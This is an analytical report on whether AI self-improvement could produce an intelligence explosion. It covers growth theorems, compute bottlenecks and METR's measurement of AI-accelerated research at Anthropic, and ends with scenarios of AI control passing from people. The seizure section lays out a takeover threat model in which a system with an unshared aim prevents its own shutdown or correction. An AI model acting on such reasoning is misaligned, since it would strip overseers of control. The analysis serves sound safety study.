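In a continuous equation, such formulas occupy a very narrow band, because a growth rate of A^1.001 is already enough for a singularity. Ord would consider them a minor detail if AI improved continuously, but AI improves in rounds.

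### The time each round takes

A company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of one full round the generation time. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, because the spread of a disease depends on both how many new infections each infection causes and how long it takes to cause them.

If every round takes six months, only 20 rounds fit into ten years, and 20 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is. So there cannot be a singularity. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a week.

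Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If A improves in rounds, its growth is singular if and only if

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the gains in A add up to infinity.

Rounds that keep getting shorter are not enough to meet the first condition. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the rounds shrink toward zero, but their total length still grows without limit. The first million rounds take about 14 times as long as the first one. Because both conditions must hold, no singularity can occur in this case, even if A grows astronomically each round. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first, and even a gain of one unit per round is enough for a singularity.

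The clearest example of a loop that meets both is an old one. In Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an essay on when to expect machines that surpass people, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. As Ord tells it, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then run on the faster computers, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, the next in three, and so on:

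2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At year 4 computers are infinitely fast.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory cannot make new chips any sooner. The first four rounds go as before and end after three years and nine months, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, every doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential and there is no singularity. At year 4 the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast.

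The growth is still fast, though. Speed now rises 16-fold each year, and by year 10 the computers are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start. If speed had kept doubling every two years, they would be only 32 times as fast.

It seems almost certain that each round of improvement has some minimum length. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, while better methods for training a large model take months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. He therefore thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin at a human pace and accelerate as machines took over more of each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then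 level off as AI neared some ceiling.

He recommends that governments consider making AI companies report their generation times. These times would be useful to know and are easier to define than intelligence, but they would not settle whether an explosion was coming, because both of his conditions concern an infinite series and any company has seen only the first few terms.

### Infinite on which scale?

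Chalmers conceded that his argument depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord's results remove part of that difficulty. Whether AI is improving faster than exponentially can depend on the choice of scale, as with Elo scores in chess. But a singularity is still a singularity on a logarithmic scale, because if a number passes every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One is the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes. A system that gets 99 per cent of tasks right fails once in a hundred, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails once in a thousand. At 100 per cent the number is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

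Ord thinks the same problem affects a popular measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Even an infinite score would show only that the model is perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. The model could still learn slowly or lack originality.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

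In the models so far, researchers are the only input that can run short. But AI research also needs experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. If a company has a million artificial researchers but can test only a hundred ideas a week, most of them will be waiting to test theirs.

Better researchers might make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, adding researchers can raise output without limit, even if computing power stays fixed. When it is below 1, adding researchers helps only up to a point. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs matter equally, ten times as many researchers on the same chips produce 1.8 times as much research, and no number of researchers can more than double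 the original output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the loop when the stock of chips stays fixed. In Jones's notation:

- If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when λ is greater than β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. Where labour and computing power matter equally, half of λ has to exceed β, so the exploding case above, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, would fade.
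- If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only when β is negative, that is, when ideas get easier to find. A fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a lab can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. Their first calculation, based on 27 yearly observations, gives σ = 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion.

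The second calculation gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two calculations differ in what counts as an experiment. The first uses raw computing power, which got cheaper. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the lab's best models, which grew enormously. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much of it. One full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much. On the first calculation, the labs moved their spending towards experiments as these got cheaper, as they would if experiments could replace staff. On the second, experiments were getting more expensive, so the same shift in spending is what we would expect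 if the labs could not do without them.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The labs do not publish how much computing power goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. The second calculation depends on how many full-size experiments a lab can run, and this assumption fixes that number instead of measuring it. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The studies may define their categories differently, but a ratio of 9:1 is hard to reconcile with 1:3. The first calculation is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu change how they price computing power, its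 estimate falls below the threshold, to 0.89.

The underlying question is whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If tests a thousandth of the size do, a lab can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size test. But this gain happens only once, so it does not change the conditions for an explosion. For labour to keep replacing computing power, AI would have to get steadily better at drawing conclusions from tests that are smaller relative to the large models.

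Some evidence counts against relying on small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, a lab that could not get more chips would gain less and less from finding them. But the labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others.

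### Several loops at once

The discussion so far assumes that the chips stay fixed. In practice, AI can also help design chips, and companies spend revenue from AI on more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a network of research fields in which progress in one makes the others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

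Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can explode if they speed each other up. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. On its own, each field has a feedback strength of 0.8, which is below 1, so its growth rate falls. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so both growth rates rise.

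In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. The date of the singularity is the weak part of this result, because growth models of this kind assume that improvements feed back continuously, whereas a real chip takes time to design and manufacture. Ord's theorem shows that there is no singularity if each round of improvement has a minimum length. The simulation is better evidence for the years of acceleration before that date, which could still happen.

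The same addition applies across companies in the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where improvements that spread between companies can make the whole field self-amplifying even though no single company is. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, since the explosion would not belong to any one company.

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and keep "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite, although their first term is closer to what Good described. The strength of their main loop is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

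return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability

The first is the ratio λ/β, which they put at 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent per point.

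Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises research effort, so they make a rough estimate. In early 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, AI's help to engineers was not clearly above zero. Sixteen points later, engineers at the company reported that AI made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9 per cent per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very probably too high.

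On this estimate the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. But the estimate averages over a period in which AI went from barely helping to helping a lot, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the nine economists write in a note for METR that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

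A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training a model, progress may speed up sharply for a while and then hit the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely. Like Chalmers, they also consider that different abilities may not improve together. AI could improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at everything else.

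### Which kind of growth would end human control

People use "explosion", "singularity" and "takeoff" for all of these patterns. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the vocabulary and finds that most of the terms appear in only one publication each. Three patterns are worth distinguishing.

If a test score doubles every year from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and then jumps to 500, the jump is a discontinuity. Growth may go back to doubling afterwards.

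Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate keeps rising, for example from 10 per cent in one month to 20 and then 30 in the following months. This does not require a sudden jump, nor does it point to a singularity, because a quantity whose monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month is still finite at any future date.

Singular growth requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough, and probably no real process can provide them.

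People could lose control of their societies without any of the three. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve. If a government takes two years to pass a law on AI, the технology it regulates will have advanced by two years when the law takes effect. With research running ten times as fast, it would have advanced by what is now twenty years of progress. The government could still override decisions on paper, but the systems it was overriding would no longer exist. People can also lose control at an ordinary pace of research, if they get used to accepting a machine's recommendations and stop checking them.

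Faster growth mainly raises the chance that one company or one system takes control before anyone can stop it. Effective compute currently grows about tenfold a year, so a lab with a three-month lead has about 1.8 times as much as its closest rival. If progress ran ten times as fast and the lead were still three months, the lab would have more than 300 times as much. A discontinuity could open a similar gap in one step. Neither case requires a singularity, so a proof that singular growth is impossible would be only weak evidence that people will stay in charge.

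## How far AI exceeds people and speeds its own development

By the end of 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and at least one leading developer was improving its models faster than it had a year earlier. These developments bear on whether AI exceeds human intellect and whether its help with AI research creates a self-reinforcing loop.

### Where AI outdoes people

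Mathematics gives the clearest comparison with people, because AI can attempt problems nobody has solved and a computer can check many of the answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra from 1939. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

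The Navier–Stokes result followed in September and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Many results about how hard other computing problems are had assumed that hypothesis, so they lost their support. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

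Lists of successes leave out the failures, but OpenAI's largest release gives a better idea of the success rate. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that it withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. No human mathematician could do that across so many fields, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

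Models still make mistakes that people rarely make. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

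The exam consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, so models fail it more often than they fail easy questions in general. The drop in consistency matters more. If errors occur at random, a system that is right 97 per cent of the time gets 20 answers in a row right only 54 per cent of the time. This hardly matters in mathematics, because an AI can produce 19 bad proofs and a proof checker will pick out the twentieth. It does matter to a central bank, which cannot try 20 interest rates and keep the best.

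AI's weakness in vision is also uneven. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning in people and models, including whether they can work out what changes when something in a scene moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category on real scenes, but people beat all the base models on simulated scenes. People had the most trouble judging distances in centimetres, scoring 71.3 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 85.6. They also tended to answer as if nothing had moved, getting 84 per cent right when the movement left the answer unchanged but 68.5 per cent when it changed the answer. These comparisons between people and models are rough because the two groups answered different subsets of the questions.

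Code can pass every test and still be poor. SWE-bench Verified is a standard test built from real software projects. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that those projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed it.

AI therefore exceeds the best people at parts of mathematics and computer science, but this is not yet superintelligence, which would have to cover nearly all intellectual work. Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers people can check quickly. There are few comparable measurements of whether AI is better or worse than people at work such as diplomacy or economic policy. However, an intelligence explosion would require AI to be good at AI research, not at nearly all intellectual work.

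### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the loop. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data on Anthropic's research and development (R&D), including test scores for unreleased models, computing power figures, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

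The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

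Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and they were less sure about broader work.

Outsiders could not have worked out the full speed-up from Anthropic's public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer internal models.

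The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic has tied a commitment to the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two.

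Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

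Two problems weaken any safeguard that depends on a measured rate of progress. The measurement is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed, and the company that has to act on the result also does the measuring.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

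That judgement is somewhat more credible because METR had expected diminishing returns to make a clear acceleration unlikely, so its staff were not simply confirming what they already believed. But this does not replace evidence that an outside statistician could reanalyse.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than self-improvement, such as a wave of hiring or a lucky discovery. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

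AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers. In McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May it criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing (METR, 2026). Even accurate answers would not show how much faster the whole company works, because a programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for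 the result.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. The argument starts from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to also give them more R&D compute, the computing power that runs experiments. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would raise it by only 46 per cent.

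METR's finding about training compute does not answer this, because a company can spend more on experiments without speeding up the growth of its largest training runs. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI caused the faster progress, partly by leading the company to spend more. But this kind of loop needs money and chip factories, and governments could slow it by limiting R&D compute, as Tadepalli also concludes.

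### What Anthropic's other numbers measure

Anthropic also stated in its securities filing of October 2026, as reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This figure does not measure how much of the code was important, or how long people spent planning and reviewing it.

The filing also says that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the second-quarter figure for a typical engineer at eight times, and said that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If code were a good measure of progress, Anthropic's research would have sped up more than fivefold between the two quarters, but METR's findings show nothing like that.

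The volume of code may still be informative. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Code takes less effort to produce when AI can write it, so people use it for jobs that were not worthwhile before. This extra code has some value, but less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

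A third figure comes closer to measuring control over the research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so any errors in how Claude judges its contribution would affect the result. The rise is large enough to matter, but "led" could mean anything from choosing the question to organising a long series of routine tests.

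Direct tests of useful skills avoid some of these problems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. AI research uses these skills directly, but a 52-fold gain on one piece of code does not make all of training 52 times as fast, because developers have already optimised much of it and other steps also take time.

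### The trend across companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation with data from many AI developers, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at the time, with 169. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which *The Epoch Brief* described as above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

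Five points equal about four months of progress at the old rate. That is a noticeable gain for one release, but companies release models at irregular intervals, so a single good score could reflect timing more than a faster pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes a longer comparison and gives firmer evidence of acceleration, with faster progress on three of four measures. For the fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, Epoch had too little early data to rule out a change in trend. The other three mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models for these subjects, where a computer can check the answers, so Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

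METR's index has the same bias. AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, so the bias matters less when judging how much AI speeds its own development than when judging whether it outdoes people in general. But researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and test scores give little information about how well AI can do that.

### Do better scores bring more discoveries?

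AI progress can also be measured by counting discoveries instead of using test scores. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR studied public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, looking for signs that language models had raised the rate. Their study came out before that autumn's results in mathematics. Such counts also depend heavily on what companies decide to publish. For example, the public record of mathematics jumped when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day, although the model had not made all its discoveries that day.

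Researchers have also tried "shadow evaluations", in which agents attempt the research questions of unpublished papers, whose authors then judge the results. This tests more of the research process than a benchmark with fixed answers does, and the agents cannot have learned the findings from a published paper. However, the authors have already chosen a question worth pursuing, so an agent could do well and still be unable to set its own research programme.

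### Is the loop strong enough?

In September 2026 the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain on Epoch's index at least doubles research effort. If Naam is right, doubling research effort would take 5 to 10 such gains.

METR's later findings allow a rough check. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by 14 points a year, the same as Epoch's trend. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would account for about 7 of those points, and larger training runs for the other 7.

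Now suppose the pace doubled to 28 points and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, or about 11 points. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so those 11 points must have come from better algorithms. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. With AI's help, algorithms supplied 18 points instead of 7, so they improved about 2.6 times as fast.
2. The extra 11 points amount to two and a half more doublings of efficiency. If research gets harder as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the problems were about 5.6 times as hard by the end of the year.
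3. Going 2.6 times as fast on problems 5.6 times as hard takes about 14 times the research effort.
4. A 14-fold increase over 28 points means that effort doubled about every 7 points, or every 1.6 gains of 4.5 points.

METR's best guess implies that the loop was too weak by a factor of about 1.6, which is well below Naam's range and close to the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues.

With less favourable numbers, the answer is much closer to Naam's. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold and AI caused half of the increase, the same steps give about four gains for each doubling of effort. Both cases fall short of a self-sustaining loop, but they average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the loop may have been stronger than average by October.

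The third step is the hardest to believe because it requires AI that mostly assists people to supply as much extra effort as a 14-fold increase in research staff. METR says a clear acceleration is surprising because it would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs. Perhaps AI helps more than the word "assistance" suggests, progress has not doubled, or research gets harder more slowly than the calculation assumes. In the last case, AI needed to supply less effort, but each unit of effort also brings more progress, so the loop would be slightly stronger.

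METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. Failing to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence that none exists, especially since bottlenecks often appear only after other parts of the process have sped up. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the extrapolation assumes the recent acceleration will continue, without showing that self-improvement can sustain it.

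### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about where automated AI research might lead. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before this acceleration showed up in the data. Seven researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms or non-profit organisations.

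Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to that automation, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

They disagreed more about what stood in the way. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements. Academics more often thought that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good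 ideas from bad, since AI can already produce many ideas.

The company researchers had seen more of the technology. One recalled hearing the same kinds of objections repeatedly while progress inside the laboratories proved them wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot".

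So far, METR's finding fits the company researchers' expectations better than the sceptics'. It does not settle the disagreement about ideas, because AI could have doubled the pace by helping people carry out their own ideas. Also, 25 interviews cannot establish what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and found 10 of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations.

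In their interviews, Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth" that eventually needs no human help. But growth can be exponential even if the rounds of improvement never get shorter, so a researcher who accepted this definition did not necessarily expect growth faster than exponential, let alone a singularity.

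### Would a discontinuity show up in the data?

METR's data show faster progress but no sudden jump. Anthropic's models improved at double their earlier pace for a year, which put them about a year ahead of the earlier trend, and that gain was spread over several models.

The difference can be hard to see from outside the company. Suppose a developer works at twice the old pace and keeps its new models private for six months. When it releases the latest one, the public sees a year's progress at the old pace in a single day, even though nothing sudden happened inside the company. A real jump could also stay hidden until the company chose to reveal it. In the interviews, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

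Tests can also hide a jump in ability when the previous model already scored close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. An index that combines many tests leaves more room for scores to rise, but only while it includes tests that the best models still fail.

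We also cannot tell from one year of faster progress whether the pace will keep rising. It may have doubled once and then settled, for example because AI has taken over the parts of research it can do easily. Or it may keep rising as each model speeds up work on the next. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, as we would expect if the pace keeps rising, but it did not consider this evidence conclusive.

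Another year of scores could distinguish these futures. Anthropic's models should gain about 28 points in the next 12 months if their pace has settled at that rate, or about 40 if the pace doubles again over that time. Neither result would rule out a later discontinuity, because past scores contain no information about a discovery that nobody has made yet.

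## How control could pass from people to machines

During an epidemic, a minister with no medical training can close a country's schools and its best epidemiologist cannot, because other people accept the minister's decision as binding. This authority is separate from the ability to decide well, so an AI could give better advice than any human expert without controlling anything.

Control also requires access and physical means. Access includes passwords, private information and a place in the decision-making process. A bank clerk who embezzles has access to the money but no authority to spend it. Physical means are the people or machines that do the work. A judge can order an eviction but needs a bailiff to enforce it.

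*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. People today are probably not much more intelligent than people were 10,000 years ago, but they are far more powerful because of what earlier generations built. A brilliant machine without tools might therefore achieve little. But it would not have to build everything from scratch, because factories, banks and computer networks already exist. It could take control of them, people could hand them over, or the institutions that run them could stop needing people. These routes are called seizure, delegation and erosion in this report.

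### Seizure

In a seizure, one AI system gets so far ahead that it can take control before anyone stops it. In general terms, the argument has four steps:

1. One system becomes far better than people and rival systems at the things that bring power, such as strategy and research.
2. It pursues an aim that the people responsible for it do not share.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off or change the aim, so the system has a reason to prevent both.
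4. Its lead is large enough for it to succeed.

The first control function to pass from people to machines is overriding decisions. Once nobody can reverse what the system does, it can take over the other four functions at any time. A complete takeover would produce a singleton, which a small group would control if the system obeyed them.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, trace this argument from Good and Bostrom to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object that nobody has observed an AI improving itself on its own. This objection is somewhat weaker now that AI is speeding up its own development, although people still make the most important contributions. They also point out, correctly, that a model can be hard to understand without having a strategy of its own, but developers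 who do not understand a model cannot easily rule out that it has the wrong aim.

Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* disputes three other premises: that people can measure and compare intelligence, that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that it will develop goals of its own. The argument does not need the first two, since a large enough lead in a few skills would be sufficient. The third objection is more serious, but a system does not have to develop a goal on its own, because training could give it one that differs slightly from what its developers wanted. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens, and the behaviour of today's AI agents provides some evidence.

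The main practical obstacle to AI seizing control is that it depends on people. It runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. As long as people do that work, a system that turned against them would risk shutting itself down. Rival systems could also block the attempt if they were almost as capable and did not join in.

These obstacles shrink as people give AI more to do. A system that already runs the power stations would not have to seize them. Similarly, military officers can overthrow a government without being cleverer than its ministers, because they already command the soldiers.

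### Delegation

In delegation, people hand decisions to a machine because it decides better, faster or more cheaply. The machine does not have to deceive or overpower anyone. The choice of how to reach a goal usually passes to the machine first, because advice that people never reject is in practice a decision.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes competitive pressure. If machines make better decisions, a company or country that insists on human ones falls behind. All of them might prefer that people kept deciding, but it is hard for any one of them to keep relying on people when the others don't.

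Suppose 200 budget officials in a finance ministry divide £500 billion a year among hospitals, schools, roads and everything else. Parliament has told them to shorten hospital waiting times and keep the deficit below 3 per cent of national income.

A ministry might start by asking an AI system to draft its budget. In the first year, officials change 30 per cent of the lines. Auditors find that most of these changes made waiting times longer, so officials make fewer the next year, and by the fifth year they change only 1 per cent of the lines. An official still signs each line, but the system now decides how to pursue the ministry's goals.

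The ministry used to pay hospitals once a quarter. The system can move money every day, such as when flu spreads or a roof collapses, and patients benefit. Soon it makes 5,000 transfers a day. Checking each one for five minutes would keep about 56 officials busy full time, so the ministry lets the payments go through automatically and cuts its staff to 30, leaving the system to carry out the budget as well.

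Waiting times fall by 10 per cent, and the auditors want to know whether the budget caused the fall. They have to estimate what would have happened under a different budget, and only the AI system has a good enough model of the hospitals. They could ask a second AI, but if both systems learned from the same data, they might make the same mistake, and their agreement would prove little. The auditors still sign the report, but machines do most of the checking.

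Then a new finance minister decides that the budget neglects the poorest regions, and rejects it. The minister has the legal right to do this, but that right has become very hard to use. The new financial year starts in three weeks, the remaining officials have never written a budget, and changing one region's share affects thousands of other lines. The only alternative in time is another draft from the same system. The minister can ask for more money for the poorest regions, but cannot tell what would be given up in return.

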